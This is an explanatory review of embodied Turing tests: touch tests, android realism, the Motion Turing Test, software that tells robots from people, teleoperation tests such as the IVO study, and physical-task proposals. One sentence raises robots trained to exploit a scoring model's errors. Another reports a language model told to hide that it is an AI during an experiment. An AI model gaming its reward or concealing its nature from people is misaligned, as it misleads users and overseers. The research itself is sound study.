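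Another 36 people first watched animations in which a picture of a hand drew the shapes. They were right about half the time for all three kinds of movement, no better than guessing. A week later, wearing sleep masks and ear muffs, they held a pen-shaped handle on a robot arm while it drew the same shapes in the air. This time, they noticed the constant speed:

| Movement of the robot arm | Participants who judged it human |
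|---|---|
| Recorded from a person | 19 of 36 (53%) |
| Artificial, speed changes with the curve | 20 of 36 (56%) |
| Artificial, constant speed | 8 of 36 (22%) |

In a study by Mignone and colleagues, participants recognised one unnatural kind of movement by touch, but did no better than chance on real human movement. They judged the better artificial version to be human just as often as they did the real movement. These results support a narrower conclusion than the researchers' claim that touch makes human movement easier to detect.

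The comparison also favours touch, because participants felt three drawings of the same kind before each decision but judged each animation separately, so they had more evidence when judging by touch. Practice is a less likely explanation for the difference, because the same people repeated the video test straight after holding the robot and did no better.

Tashiro and colleagues' test of a board-game robot arm supports the same conclusion. Changes in the arm's timing affected people's impressions when they sat in front of it but not when they watched it on video. That evidence is weak too. If both results hold up, a company can't rely on an online survey of video clips to find out whether its robot will feel natural to work with.

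People may also be poor at saying which cues they use. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2026), 21 people who had judged a robot's handwriting rated how much various factors had influenced them, on a scale from 1 to 5. The position of the strokes scored highest at 3.71, followed by their order (3.57) and force (3.52), while speed scored lowest at 2.81. Yet the versions of each drawing in Mignone's experiment differed only in speed, and people detected the difference by touch. Both findings could be right, because people may pay little attention to speed when they can also judge the shapes of letters. But researchers who relied only on the questionnaire might conclude that a constant speed does no harm.

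Taking part can also make a judge less accurate, because the task draws her attention away from her partner. Knorr and colleagues report that people were less likely to detect the program when they concentrated on the game rather than on their partner. Over the session, participants got better at recognising humans but worse at recognising the program, and they said they felt more "in the flow". They were less accurate when leading than in either of the other two roles, even though leading gave them the most freedom to test their partner.

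None of these experiments compared a person who took part in an exchange with someone who watched the same exchange. The arm in Mignone's experiment drew its shapes regardless of what the participant did, so holding it was more like observing by touch than interacting. Researchers could test the difference by recording rounds of the mirror game and showing them to new judges. If the judges did better than the players, the players' attention was probably the problem, while a worse result would suggest that some of the evidence comes from feeling how a partner responds to you.

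## Tests by appearance and movement

Participants in the handshake and mirror-game tests knew their partner might be a machine and looked for signs of one. In everyday life, people often only glance at a stranger and have no reason to suspect that the stranger is a robot. The Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, who has built lifelike robots for more than 20 years according to Nautilus' *How Human Is Human?* (2026), tested whether an android could pass for human under those everyday conditions.

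### Androids at a glance

Ishiguro's team put an android called Repliee behind a curtain, opened the curtain for two seconds and asked people to name the colour of a cloth. Nobody told them about the android. When Repliee kept still, 70% of people realised they had seen a robot, according to Scientific American's *Android Science*. When it made the slight movements that people make without noticing, only about 30% did.

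A little movement helped the android pass as human, probably because living people are never completely still. Ishiguro's collaborator Takashi Minato said that subtle faults in an android's movement make it seem strange, but two seconds leave little time for such faults to appear. People were also busy looking at the cloth and might have spotted the android if asked to look for one, so the test doesn't show how well people can detect an android when they try. Ishiguro and Nishio point out in *Building artificial humans to understand humans* that we can't see an android's internal mechanism and so may believe it is human.

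Telling people to expect a robot creates a different problem, because they may assume one is present when it isn't. In an experiment that the roboticist David Silvera-Tawil described in 2015, participants had five seconds to tell a human from a female android, both seated and wearing the same outfit. When the researchers repeated the test with two humans, about half of the participants said they couldn't tell which was the robot.

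An engineer learns little about what to fix from a pass or fail based on a glance. In *The Multimodal Turing Test for Realistic Humanoid Robots with Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, Strathearn and Ma (2020) proposed grading an android in four stages. It must look real when still, then move naturally, then speak with a convincing voice and matching mouth movements, and finally respond to people with suitable emotions. To pass the whole test, it must do all four at once.

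Within each stage, judges would also compare single features, such as an eye or a mouth, with a human's. The reason, according to a World Economic Forum article on the test, is that one badly moving eye can spoil an otherwise realistic face, and a judge who sees only the whole face may not know what is wrong. Comparing single features could help engineers find the causes of the uncanny valley.

An eye and a mouth that each pass alone may still fail together, although the article argues that they should pass if they seem to belong to a person of the same age and gender. Suppose an android's mouth smiles perfectly and its eyes crinkle perfectly, but half a second after the mouth moves. Judges would pass each feature if they saw it alone, but they would fail the whole face. Separate tests can find a bad part, but only a test of the whole android can show whether the parts work together.

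### The robot that had to prove it was one

In November 2025, the Chinese electric-car maker XPeng unveiled a humanoid robot called IRON, which walked along a stage like a fashion model. A soft covering hid its joints, and many people online insisted that it was a woman in disguise.

City News Service's *Too Human to Be a Robot* reports that XPeng's chief executive, He Xiaopeng, released a video of IRON's insides the next morning. That evening, the company switched the robot on in front of an audience and cut open the covering on its leg. Gordon's (2025) Fortune article, *China's robots—from 'factory brains' to vacuums that can pick up your socks*, confirms that an engineer cut through the "skin" and webbed "muscle" to reveal the machinery. IRON then walked across the stage again.

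Even this didn't convince everyone. One reader of New Atlas' *Insanely lifelike robot cut open to prove it's not a human* (2025) commented that IRON was "obviously an amputee", perhaps as a joke, and another complained that nobody had taken the covering off its head. Dao Insights' *Chinese company creates humanoid robot so lifelike they’re asked to prove its* reports claims that a person with a prosthetic leg was inside.

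This doesn't count as passing a Turing test, because the viewers weren't comparing IRON with a person under equal conditions. They had reason to suspect a trick, since Tesla had announced its own humanoid in 2021 by putting a dancer in a bodysuit on stage. IRON also only had to walk better than people thought a robot could, so someone who expects robots to shuffle may conclude that a person is inside even if the walk doesn't look perfectly human. The mechanical leg rules out a person wearing the robot, but someone could still have been steering it.

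### The Motion Turing Test

A fairer comparison would put people and robots in the same costume, so that only their movement differed. In 1973 the Swedish psychologist Gunnar Johansson hid people's appearance by filming them in the dark with small lights on their joints. Viewers still recognised a walking person from about a dozen moving dots.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Motion Turing Test*, used a digital costume. A robot passes their Motion Turing Test if people can't reliably tell from its body movement whether a human or a robot is performing. To see how close robots are to passing, they built HHMotion, a collection of 1,000 five-second clips of 15 kinds of action.

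Half of the clips show humanoid robots, from 11 different models. Of these, 257 show real robots, many of them performing at events such as the 2025 World Humanoid Robot Games, and 243 show simulated robots. Of the 500 human clips, 365 come from 10 volunteers and 135 from YouTube. The volunteers sometimes imitated robots to make the test harder.

Software estimated the position of the body in every frame and transferred it to a plain digital figure. Thirty people then rated each figure's movement from 0 (completely robotic) to 5 (indistinguishable from a human), without knowing where the clip came from. Each person rated all 1,000 clips, which took nearly 17 hours on average. The raters were students and researchers aged 20 to 30, according to the supplement to *Towards Motion Turing Test*.

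The researchers kept 25 of the 30 raters. They dropped anyone who was both in the quarter whose scores were furthest from the group's average and in the quarter whose rankings of the clips agreed least with the group's. This should remove careless raters, but it may also remove people who notice things that others miss. The remaining raters still agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.55 between their rankings and the group's, where 1 is perfect agreement.

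The table shows average scores for some of the actions. Where there is a dash, the published tables give no simulated score.

| Action | Humans | Simulated robots | Real robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting | 4.18 | – | 2.63 |
| Walking | 3.92 | – | 2.61 |
| Dancing | 3.47 | 2.50 | 2.26 |
| Table tennis | 4.33 | – | 2.09 |
| Kicking a ball | 3.93 | 2.70 | 1.79 |
| Running | 3.73 | 2.45 | 1.47 |
| Boxing | 3.76 | 2.41 | 1.23 |
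| Jumping | 4.43 | 1.97 | 1.20 |

Real robots came closest to humans in dancing and walking, and did worst in jumping and boxing. Li and colleagues conclude that robots can reproduce steady or rhythmic movements fairly well but struggle when they have to move several limbs quickly, react, or deal with contact.

Simulated robots scored higher than real ones in all five actions with both figures. A simulated robot has no worn joints or slow motors, which may explain some of the difference. But the simulated clips also had an advantage because they came from recordings of people that other researchers had fitted to a robot's joints, while the real robots ran control software from 28 teams. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much more human a given robot would look with perfect hardware.

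A score of 5 is the wrong pass mark, because people averaged only 3.13 for skiing, less than simulated robots got for waving (3.35). A robot that scored 4 for walking would have done slightly better than the humans.

XPeng's IRON, which Li and colleagues tested separately after its launch, did better, with an average rating of 4.36 compared with 3.92 for human walking. This is only one robot, and companies tend to show a new product at its best, but the result suggests that the people who saw a human walk in IRON were responding to its movement as well as its shape. The robots with much lower scores in the table were performing only a few months earlier.

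### What the ratings leave open

The plain figures came from GVHMR, a program designed to work out a person's pose from ordinary video. Li and colleagues chose it because programs designed for particular robots did badly on other robots. To check its accuracy, they marked 14 joints by hand in 50 robot videos. GVHMR's estimates were off by an average of 28 pixels, compared with 58 to 66 for three other human-pose programs.

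Much of the same team later tested GVHMR on simulated robots whose exact joint angles were known (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2026, *HumanoidPose*). Its estimates were wrong by an average of 28 degrees per joint, and it had particular trouble with small robots such as the Unitree G1. Retraining it on robots reduced the error to about 14 degrees. Some of the original error came from converting a human skeleton into a robot's, a step that the Motion Turing Test didn't need. On real videos, the original GVHMR also located joints in the image nearly as well as the team's new robot-specific program, though that doesn't measure errors in depth.

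These errors could help or hurt the robots. Software that has learned how people move may replace an odd robot pose with a more human one. It may also make a figure jerk because the robot's limbs aren't proportioned like a person's, and raters would then blame the robot for the software's mistake. The researchers checked every clip by hand and removed obvious failures, but a 15-degree error in an elbow is hard to see. It would be better to animate the figure from the robot's own joint sensors and see whether the ratings change. Pose software is also improving. *Vision as Proprioception* (2026) combines features from human-pose software with a model of how each robot's joints work, and is more accurate on real humanoids than the methods it was compared with.

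A five-second clip is long enough to show a jump but not much else. A person walking at a normal pace takes about ten steps in that time, so a rater has little chance to notice that a robot repeats the same step exactly. The researchers also trimmed each clip to a simple, complete action. A robot that stumbles once a minute could therefore score well, and raters never see how it reacts to a push or to another person.

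The ratings also don't directly measure whether people can tell a robot from a human, which is what the test is for. Averages of 2.61 and 3.92 show which looks more human, but not how often a judge would mistake the robot for the human.

For a rough estimate, suppose that ratings for robot and human walking each follow a bell curve, and that a judge who sees one clip of each picks the figure she would rate higher. She will pick the robot about 18% of the time if the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point, and about 27% of the time if it is 1.5 points. The same pair of averages could therefore put a walking robot either below or above ELIZA's 23% in the written test.

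A forced choice avoids this problem. *Long-Term Composition of Human-Object Interactions* (2026) uses one to compare animations of people moving around a room. Viewers watch two plain grey figures side by side and must choose which "moves more like a real human", with no option to call them equal. They then say whether the difference was clear or subtle, or whether they were almost guessing. Researchers could show viewers a robot and a person in the same way, and count how often they choose the robot.

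Rating scales, like the noisy handshakes in the touch tests, can show which of two bad robots is better, but the ratings are hard to interpret without human scores. In *Robot Learning from Human Demonstrations*, a simulated robot arm's handwriting averaged 71.5 on a scale from 0 (a printed font) to 100 (human writing). How close that is to human depends on how real handwriting would score.

Moving naturally is also different from being human. When Li and colleagues' volunteers imitated robots, some of their dance clips scored almost the same as the robots they were copying. The raters correctly judged that the movement looked robotic, but it would have been a mistake to conclude that a robot had made it.

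### Software as the judge

The rating took 500 hours, so Li and colleagues tried to automate it. They used two AI models that can interpret video, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-VL-Plus, to rate the plain figures. They also trained a small model of their own, PTR-Net, on 80% of the clips and tested it on the rest. The table compares each model's scores with the human average.

| Judge | Average error, in points | Correlation with the human ranking |
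|---|---|---|
| Gemini, asked for a score | 1.31 | 0.16 |
| Gemini, told to reason step by step | 1.60 | 0.14 |
| Gemini, told to assess posture, coordination and stability | 1.27 | 0.23 |
| Qwen | 1.77 | None, because its scores did not vary |
| PTR-Net | 0.58 | 0.68 |

The general-purpose models performed poorly, though both date from 2025 and newer ones may do better. PTR-Net matched the group's ranking more closely (0.68) than the average human rater did (0.55). It was trained on ratings averaged across many people, which smooths out individual quirks.

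PTR-Net predicts people's ratings, including their mistakes, so even a perfectly accurate version would give a high score to a robot that fooled the raters. Li and colleagues suggest using it to train robots by rewarding movements that it scores highly. That could make robots move more naturally, or teach them to exploit PTR-Net's errors.

In their 2026 workshop paper, *I-Robot*, Kim, Choi and colleagues worry that a humanoid in ordinary clothes can now pass for a person on a security camera. A criminal could create a false alibi by dressing a robot as himself and sending it past a camera across town. The team collected movements from people and 38 humanoid models performing the same 11 kinds of action, then used the correct labels to train a program to distinguish people from robots by their poses alone.

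One branch of the program analyzes the sequence of poses, and the other analyzes the change from each pose to the next, which makes sudden stops and unusually even speeds easier to detect. The program learns how much weight to give each kind of evidence. It consistently did better than standard software for classifying movement.

Beating other software doesn't establish how often the program would be right about a stranger on a street. Even a high accuracy could be misleading when robots are rare. Suppose the program was right 95% of the time about both robots and people, and a city used it on 100,000 passers-by, 10 of whom were robots. It would probably flag nine or ten of the robots and about 5,000 people. It would be more useful to a detective who already thought there was an even chance that the figure in a suspicious recording was a robot, because a positive result would raise that chance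 to 95%.

As Gan and colleagues note, Kim and colleagues also represent robots with a model of the human body. Their program may therefore have learned to recognise the errors that pose software makes on robots, as well as the way robots move. Those errors could change when a robot wears a coat. The program might also misclassify a person with an unusual walk as a robot, which would be serious if a court relied on it.

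Software still has advantages over a human judge. A person watching a five-second clip gets an overall impression, while a program can compare the positions of 20 joints in each of 150 frames. The program also learns from thousands of labelled examples, whereas Li and colleagues' raters had to rely on their own idea of how people move. If robots differ from people in a way that nobody expects, such as how the left hip moves just before a turn, a program can still find the difference.

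Some differences may be too small to see. A healthy adult's strides vary in duration by around 2%, or about 20 milliseconds for a one-second stride. That is less than one frame of ordinary video, so a viewer could hardly tell a normal walk from a perfectly regular one. A program could detect the regularity by averaging over many strides, as long as errors in the pose estimates didn't hide it, but five seconds would probably be too short.

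*Inverting Retargeting* shows how much information movement can carry without people noticing. The researchers trained a program to infer a person's age, weight, height and gender from their movements after software had converted those movements to the joints of a Unitree G1 robot. Older people turned their trunks less, for example, and heavier people moved their hips through a smaller range during strenuous actions. The robot's body was the same each time, but it still moved a little like the person it was copying. A program that looks for signs of a human could therefore find them in a robot.

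## Tests that ask whether a person or a program controls the robot

If a robot that copies a person's movements keeps some of that person's way of moving, a judge might be able to tell when a person is controlling it. Several research teams have built Turing tests to find out whether judges can do this. A hidden person controls the robot in some sessions, software controls the same robot in others, and the judge has to say which it was. The robot's metal fingers and noisy motors can't serve as clues, because they are present in both cases.

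The set-up is like a Wizard of Oz study in which participants know that a person may be controlling the robot. Robots suit such tests well. Wykowska, Chaminade and Cheng (2016), in *Embodied artificial agents for understanding human social cognition*, note that researchers can split a robot's movement into parts, repeat each part exactly and study its effect separately, which they could never do with a human actor.

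The drawback of these tests is that the person has to work within the robot's limits. Suppose the operator's only control is a button that makes the robot take a package. She can't show how she would adjust her grip or wait for someone to let go, so the robot takes the package the same way whether she or a program presses the button. A judge who can't tell which of them is in control therefore learns nothing about how well the program handles packages.

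### The robot dog

An early test of this kind used the robot dog AIBO. In *Ascribing Moral Value and the Embodied Turing Test*, the researchers wanted to know what it would take for people to treat an artificial agent as having moral value. As a first step, they looked for the kind of independent, adaptable social behaviour that people know from animals. In three versions of the test, they asked participants to tell whether a person or AIBO's own software was controlling the robot. The participants did no better than guessing.

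People would have to guess whether a person or a program controlled the robot if the software were as lifelike as a human operator, if the remote control let the operator do very little, or if they didn't know what to look for. The paper favours the last explanation and concludes that people had too little experience of robots to judge AIBO's behaviour.

One way to check whether judges can tell a program from a person is to include a program they should be able to identify, as the San Diego experiment did with ELIZA. A few sessions with a deliberately crude AIBO program would have provided the same check.

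### Differences in timing

Other researchers have tested whether people can tell the difference from the timing of a single action. In *Humans are Well Tuned to Detecting Agents Among Non-agents* (Wykowska, Kajopoulos and colleagues, 2015), a robot arm pointed left or right, and then an F or a T flashed up on one side. Participants had to identify the letter and, after each block of trials, say whether a person or a program had been setting off the arm. The arm moved the same way every time, but the program started it after a fixed delay, while a person's reaction time varies.

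Nobody told the participants to listen or look for this. They were still right 64% of the time in the first experiment, which used two small arms below a picture of a face, and 57% in the second, which used the humanoid robot NAO. Both figures are better than chance, but the experiments had only 20 and 16 participants, respectively.

In the second experiment, no one controlled the robot. For the "human" blocks, the researchers replayed recorded reaction times that averaged 465 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 140. For the other blocks, they used 465 milliseconds every time. So the participants were detecting only irregular timing, and a program could have passed by replaying the recording.

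The human timing averaged 454 milliseconds when participants mistook it for a program's, and 476 milliseconds when they identified it correctly. Wykowska and colleagues suggest that people expect a program to be quick.

Participants' beliefs about the controller had no clear effect on their behavior. In the first experiment, they identified the letter 43 milliseconds faster when the arm had pointed to the correct side. This advantage did not depend on whether a person or a program controlled the arm, or on which one participants thought was in control. With NAO, the pointing had no significant effect.

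Some people are better than others at telling whether a person or a program controls a robot. Wykowska, Kajopoulos and colleagues (2015), in *Autistic traits and sensitivity to human-like features of robot behavior*, ran a similar test on the timing of a humanoid's eye movements. Healthy adults with fewer autistic traits were more sensitive to the difference between fixed and human timing, though they weren't aware what the difference was. Whether a robot passes could therefore depend partly on who volunteers to judge it.

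### Did iCub pass?

A program that always waits the same length of time before responding is easy to recognise. In *Human-like behavioral variability blurs the distinction between a human and a machine*, Ciardo, De Tommaso and Wykowska (2022) varied their program's delays. Each participant sat beside iCub and watched coloured shapes appear on a screen. The participant pressed a button for one colour, and iCub pressed one for the other.

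In the Italian Institute of Technology's *Human-like features in robot behaviour*, two people took part at a time, each teamed with a robot. The robot's presses came either from the person in the other team, who was in another room, or from a program that slightly varied an average human response profile. The program's reaction times fell within the human range but were not distributed like people's, which typically cluster towards the fast end with a long tail of slow ones. In the recordings used with NAO, for example, the average was 465 milliseconds and the median was 438.

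Participants gave their verdict after 100 trials. Wells reports in *A new robotic twist on the “Turing test” fools human subjects* that they were right 50% of the time when a program had controlled iCub. They were right more often when a person had controlled it. Ciardo and colleagues count this as a pass for the program.

Whether the program passes depends on how often people call it human compared with how often they call a real operator human. People who are right about the program half the time call it human the other half. If they call a real operator human 60% of the time, they can partly tell the two apart, even though they seem to be guessing about the program. Popular Science's *How an AI managed to confuse humans in an imitation game* reports a slightly different result, that people were wrong about the program more than half the time. If they called the program human 60% of the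 time, as often as the operator, they couldn't tell the two apart and the program passed.

The experiment suggests that people notice when a robot's timing doesn't vary, but have more trouble when it varies by a human amount in an unnatural pattern. That makes sense, because a few button presses are enough to show that a partner's timing varies, but many more are needed to show the pattern. However, this comparison is between separate studies that used different robots and tasks.

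### How people test a character

A judge who can interact freely, rather than only press buttons, can probe a partner and may look for other things, such as whether the partner reacts at all. In *A Non-Verbal Turing Test*, people exchanged glances with an on-screen face that was always controlled by a computer, though they thought a person might be controlling it. When they believed their partner was cooperating, they judged it human if its gaze reliably responded to theirs, and cared less whether it looked at the same thing as they did. A distracting second task did not change this.

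Zhang and colleagues did the reverse in React to This. They told participants that software controlled all six on-screen characters, but a person did. Since no program took part, the experiment couldn't measure how often one would pass. It is more useful as a record of what people do when they have a minute to find out what a character can do.

The 20 participants started 1,111 interactions in about 120 minutes, or roughly nine a minute. They bent down or raised an arm to see if the character would copy them, moved from side to side to see if it would follow, pretended to poke it, and pulled exaggerated faces. Some greeted it with a namaste, and others threw punches or fired imaginary handguns. Most of these tests would work on any character, but some depended on its looks, such as trying to peel the banana or complimenting the penguin on its scarf.

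A program that reacts to each gesture separately would soon make mistakes. One participant used three gestures in a row to say "I like you", two pointing gestures and a heart shape. Shrugs could mean "I don't know" or "ta-da", and Zhang and colleagues had to look at the person's face to tell which.

Eight participants suspected that a person was controlling at least one character, and nine thought the characters were fully autonomous. One gave no clear answer, and another's answer was lost because the video was corrupted. Some took a quick reaction as a sign of a person, while one thought it made a character more likely to be autonomous. Three said they would have expected more from characters with a human operator, although the characters they had just met did have one. Nobody suspected that a person was controlling the banana or the toilet, perhaps because people expected so little of them.

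Network faults sometimes delayed the characters' reactions, and four participants mentioned delays when discussing how intelligent the characters seemed. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend removing such delays from future tests and comparing only characters that look alike. They also want participants to meet both human-controlled and autonomous characters and try to tell them apart, as people did in the iCub experiment.

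### A robot that answers questions and takes packages

In *AI or Human?*, Hriscu, Sanfeliu and Garrell (2025) made that comparison with IVO, a two-armed robot at a laboratory in Barcelona. IVO could talk, drive around and take a package from someone's hand. Each of the 34 participants did two tasks with it. In one, they asked it about a fictional university building, as they might ask a concierge. In the other, they held a small package and decided whether to give it to IVO.

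Participants did each task twice. In one round, IVO stayed in place and moved only its arm. In the other, it drove up to the participant, kept its head turned towards them and carried the package to a drop-off point if they handed it over. After each of the four interactions, participants judged whether the operator had been a human or an AI, which produced 136 answers.

Seventeen participants had a human operator all four times, and the other 17 had GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. The human operators typed their replies, and IVO spoke both their replies and the model's in the same synthetic voice. For questions about the building, both kinds of operator had to stick to the same document. The researchers based the model's instructions on how people had replied in a pilot study and told the model not to reveal that it was an AI.

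Since a language model can reply much faster than a person can type, they also slowed it down:

delay in seconds = 1 + 0.3 × number of characters in the input

The 0.3 varied slightly at random. An input of 40 characters would hold up the reply by about 13 seconds.

Participants identified the operator correctly in 71 of the 136 interactions, or 52.2%. That is no better than chance, and it did not vary with the task or with whether IVO drove around. The totals hide how lopsided the answers were:

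| Who was in control | Participant answered "human" | Participant answered "AI" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | 18 | 50 | 68 |
| The program | 15 | 53 | 68 |
| Both | 33 | 103 | 136 |

People answered "AI" about three-quarters of the time, whoever was in control. As a result, they recognised the program 78% of the time but a human controller only 26% of the time. Neither figure alone shows how well they could tell the two apart.

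### Separating sensitivity from bias

Signal detection theory separately measures how well people can tell two things apart and how readily they give one of the answers. It assumes that each interaction leaves the participant with an impression somewhere on a scale from machine-like to human, with impressions of the program forming one bell curve and impressions of a person forming another. The participant answers "human" when an impression is above some threshold.

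Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. If d′ is 0, the participant can't tell the operators apart. Bias (c) is how far the threshold lies above or below the midpoint between the curves. In this test, a positive c means the participant is reluctant to answer "human".

d′ = z(person called human) − z(program called human)

c = −½ × [z(person called human) + z(program called human)]

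The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. In Barcelona, participants called a person human in 18 of 68 cases, which gives −0.63, and the program human in 15 of 68, which gives −0.77. Sensitivity is −0.63 + 0.77, or about 0.14, and bias is half of 0.63 + 0.77, or about 0.70.

With a sensitivity of 0.14, even someone with no bias would be right only about 53% of the time, so the habit of answering "AI" does not explain the low score. In the virtual-reality mirror game, judges called real people human in 74% of rounds and the program human in 27%, which works out to a sensitivity of about 1.26 and almost no bias.

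The bias makes several other results look more meaningful than they are. Hriscu and colleagues report that the program sometimes hallucinated answers to questions that its document did not cover, and that these answers "clearly revealed its artificial nature". Participants recognised the program in 6 of those 8 cases, or 75%, but they recognised it in 78% of all its interactions, so the hallucinations apparently did not make it easier to recognise.

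The same goes for slow replies. Participants gave slowness as a reason for 68% of their "AI" answers and 61% of their "human" answers, so only slightly more often for "AI". The researchers describe a strong link based on the raw counts, 70 and 20, but participants answered "AI" three times as often as "human".

Participants paired with the program were more often right when they felt confident, but those paired with a person were more often wrong when they felt confident. Hriscu and colleagues think people may have had a clearer idea of how an AI communicates than of how a person communicates. A simpler possibility is that participants felt most confident when they answered "AI". Their confident answers would then tend to be right about the program and wrong about the person, even if they couldn't tell the two apart.

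With judges like these, the result depends heavily on the pass mark. Zhang and colleagues would pass a program if most people thought a person was in control. The program in Barcelona failed by that rule, but so did the human operators. It did well by another rule, under which a program passes if judges can't tell it from a person.

### Why almost everyone sounded like an AI

The machine spoke in a synthetic voice and took a long time to answer, so "AI" was a natural guess for participants. The human operators also had to follow instructions and keep to a document. Their language was even more formal than the program's, and some participants wondered whether someone had told the operators to imitate an AI. Only two people operated IVO, one for 12 participants and the other for 5, so the results for human control depend heavily on their individual writing styles.

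Participants could have used speed to tell the program from a person. The program was much slower because of a delay meant to make it seem human. Dividing the average length of a conversation by the average number of exchanges gives about 22 seconds per exchange with a person and 40 with the program in the information task, and about 16 and 27 seconds in the package task.

But each participant met only one kind of operator, so they had nothing to compare it with. Someone who waits 40 seconds for a robot's answer doesn't know whether a human operator would have taken 20. Participants might have done better if they had each met both operators and then picked the one they thought was human, as in the San Diego test. Having to pick one would also have prevented them from calling every operator an AI.

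The sample is too small to rule this out. Hriscu and colleagues' statistical tests treat the 136 answers as independent, but each participant answered four times about the same operator, and their earlier answers probably influenced their later ones. If the answers were independent, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.6. If everyone simply repeated their first answer, there would in effect be only 34 answers, and the range would be twice as wide. At the top of that wider range, an unbiased judge would be right about 70% of the time. The bias towards "AI" is large enough to remain clear even with 34 answers.

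### What a test of movement would need

IVO's arm can't have helped anyone identify the operator, except through the timing of its movements, because both operators used the same software to drive, reach and take the package. The person started the software through an interface, and the language model started it by adding a signal to its reply. The participants were in effect taking a written Turing test with the replies spoken through a loudspeaker, which is why it made no difference whether IVO drove around or stayed put.

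Programs have had more trouble producing the movement themselves, as in the mirror game and the handshake test. The robot partner in the wrist-tracking experiment did pass, but it only had to turn a handle back and forth.

An experiment that tested movement as thoroughly as the Barcelona experiment tested conversation would have to let the operator control the robot's whole arm, for example by moving their own arm in a motion-capture suit. The operator would also need to feel the package's weight through their gloves, since a person who can't feel it will grip it clumsily. The program would have the same cameras, touch sensors and delay between command and movement as the operator, and neither would speak.

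The judge should be free to disrupt the handover by holding on to the package too long, pulling it back, or handing over a heavy one without warning. A person would adjust, but a program that has learned only the usual handover might not. Each judge would meet both controllers in random order and try to pick the human. If people can really pick correctly 60% of the time, the researchers would need about 200 judges, each choosing once, to have an 80% chance of detecting that they do better than guessing.

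The researchers would also have to check that the operator still seems human through the robot. A slow or stiff arm could make even a person seem mechanical, as the motorised handle may have done in the wrist-tracking experiment. Before the main test, judges could compare a practised operator with a deliberately crude program. If they couldn't tell the two apart, the robot would need better controls before anyone used it to test a more advanced program.

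## Tests that judge physical work by its result

Someone who asks a robot to clear the dinner table may not care whether it moves like a person or who is controlling it, as long as the table ends up clear. Charles Ortiz, Anthony Zador and Jim Fan have each proposed a successor to Turing's game that tests physical skills like this, but would score them in very different ways.

### Three proposals

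Ortiz, who directed an AI laboratory at the speech-recognition company Nuance, proposed giving a machine a bag of parts and asking it to build something. His construction challenge tests language, perception, reasoning and action together, as Marcus, Rossi and Veloso explain in *Beyond the Turing Test* (2016).

Ortiz suggested two tracks. In one, the robot would follow instructions to put together something like a tent or a bookshelf. In the other, it would get toy blocks and a series of increasingly hard requests, such as building a wall, then a house, then a garage for the house. In both, it would also have to explain what it had done.

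When a robot builds a bookshelf and explains its work, a judge can score it without comparing it with a human builder. The judge checks whether the bookshelf matches the instructions and whether the explanation matches the bookshelf. The explanation can show whether the robot has noticed a mistake, such as a backwards shelf, which it must do before it can fix it. But a language model that had no part in the building can now supply a fluent explanation, so the judge should ask about details, such as which screws were left over.

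In BuilderBench, a more recent test that also involves building, a program controls a simulated robot that has to copy a target structure in blocks. Researchers can measure its progress by the fraction of blocks in place. According to Princeton's *AI Agents that Generate Knowledge Must Learn via Interaction*, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash made some progress but failed the hard tasks, which require a program to try things out and learn from the results. Newer models may do better.

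In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) propose comparing artificial animals with living ones, one species at a time. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. The artificial animals could be robots or simulations. Researchers would begin with simple creatures such as worms and flies and work up to primates, whereas Harnad's Total Turing Test compares machines only with people.

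The embodied Turing test would compare an artificial animal's behaviour with the detailed recordings biologists have made of the living species. The proposal describes the pass mark in two ways, as skill similar to the living animal's and as behaviour nobody could tell apart from it. An artificial beaver could meet the first standard but fail the second by building a dam that held back the water but had all its branches in perfectly parallel rows. A biologist would know at once that no beaver had built it.

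Zador and colleagues chose animals because they think that most of the work of building general AI is in the perception and movement that animals share, and that human-level intelligence would then be a much smaller step. AI has since developed in the opposite order. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that language models could solve International Mathematical Olympiad problems while making a sandwich was still exceptionally hard for a robot. Animals' skills evidently didn't have to come first, but Zador and colleagues seem to have been right that they are the harder part.

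Fan, a director of AI at the chipmaker Nvidia, proposed his Physical Turing Test in a talk published as Sequoia Capital's *The Physical Turing Test* (2025). In his example, you leave your house in a mess after a party and come home to find it clean, with a candlelit dinner on the table. If you can't tell whether a person or a machine did the work, the machine passes. humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* (2026) quotes a shorter version from a later talk: "you cannot tell whether a human or a robot did the task."

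Fan described a situation but not a procedure for testing it. To turn it into an experiment, researchers would have to make the same mess in many homes, send a person to some and a robot to the others, and ask judges which had cleaned each home. They would also have to choose the person carefully, because a robot that can't match a professional cleaner might easily match an untrained person in a hurry.

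### What the judge misses

Ortiz's judge can watch the robot build and question it afterwards, and Zador's researchers record everything the artificial animal does. Fan's judge is out of the house while the robot works, so the robot doesn't have to look human, and nobody needs a screen, a stylus or artificial skin to hide its metal fingers.

A judge who sees only the result misses how the robot did the work and how long it took. The robot may have knocked a candle towards the curtains and caught it, or gripped a plate hard enough to leave a hairline crack underneath. If it broke a glass and threw away the pieces, the judge will find out only by counting the glasses.

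She also can't tell whether the robot had help. A robotics company that uses software from Physical Intelligence, an American developer of AI models for robots, says a newer model has reduced fatigue for its "remote intervention team". The company's customers can't tell from a packed box whether that team intervened.

### Clearing a table

Suppose a robot has to put everything away after four people finish dinner. The table below lists some of what it has to deal with.

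| Object | Perception | Grasping | Planning | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-full glass | See clear glass and the water level | Hold it firmly without cracking it | Empty it before turning it over | Mop up a spill before it reaches someone's phone |
| Fork | Find a thin, shiny object lying flat | Get a fingertip under the edge | Carry several at once | Find one that has fallen under a chair |
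| Dirty plates | Notice bones and leftovers | Keep the stack level | Scrape them first, and put the largest at the bottom | Stop and put the stack down if it starts to slide |
| Napkin | Tell cloth from paper | Pinch something soft | Take cloth to the laundry and paper to the bin | Take a cloth one back out of the bin |
| Candle | Check whether it is lit | Keep hot wax from running | Put it out before moving it | Let spilled wax set, then scrape it off |
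| Tabletop | See dried sauce on dark wood | Press evenly with the cloth | Wipe last | Wipe again if there are streaks |

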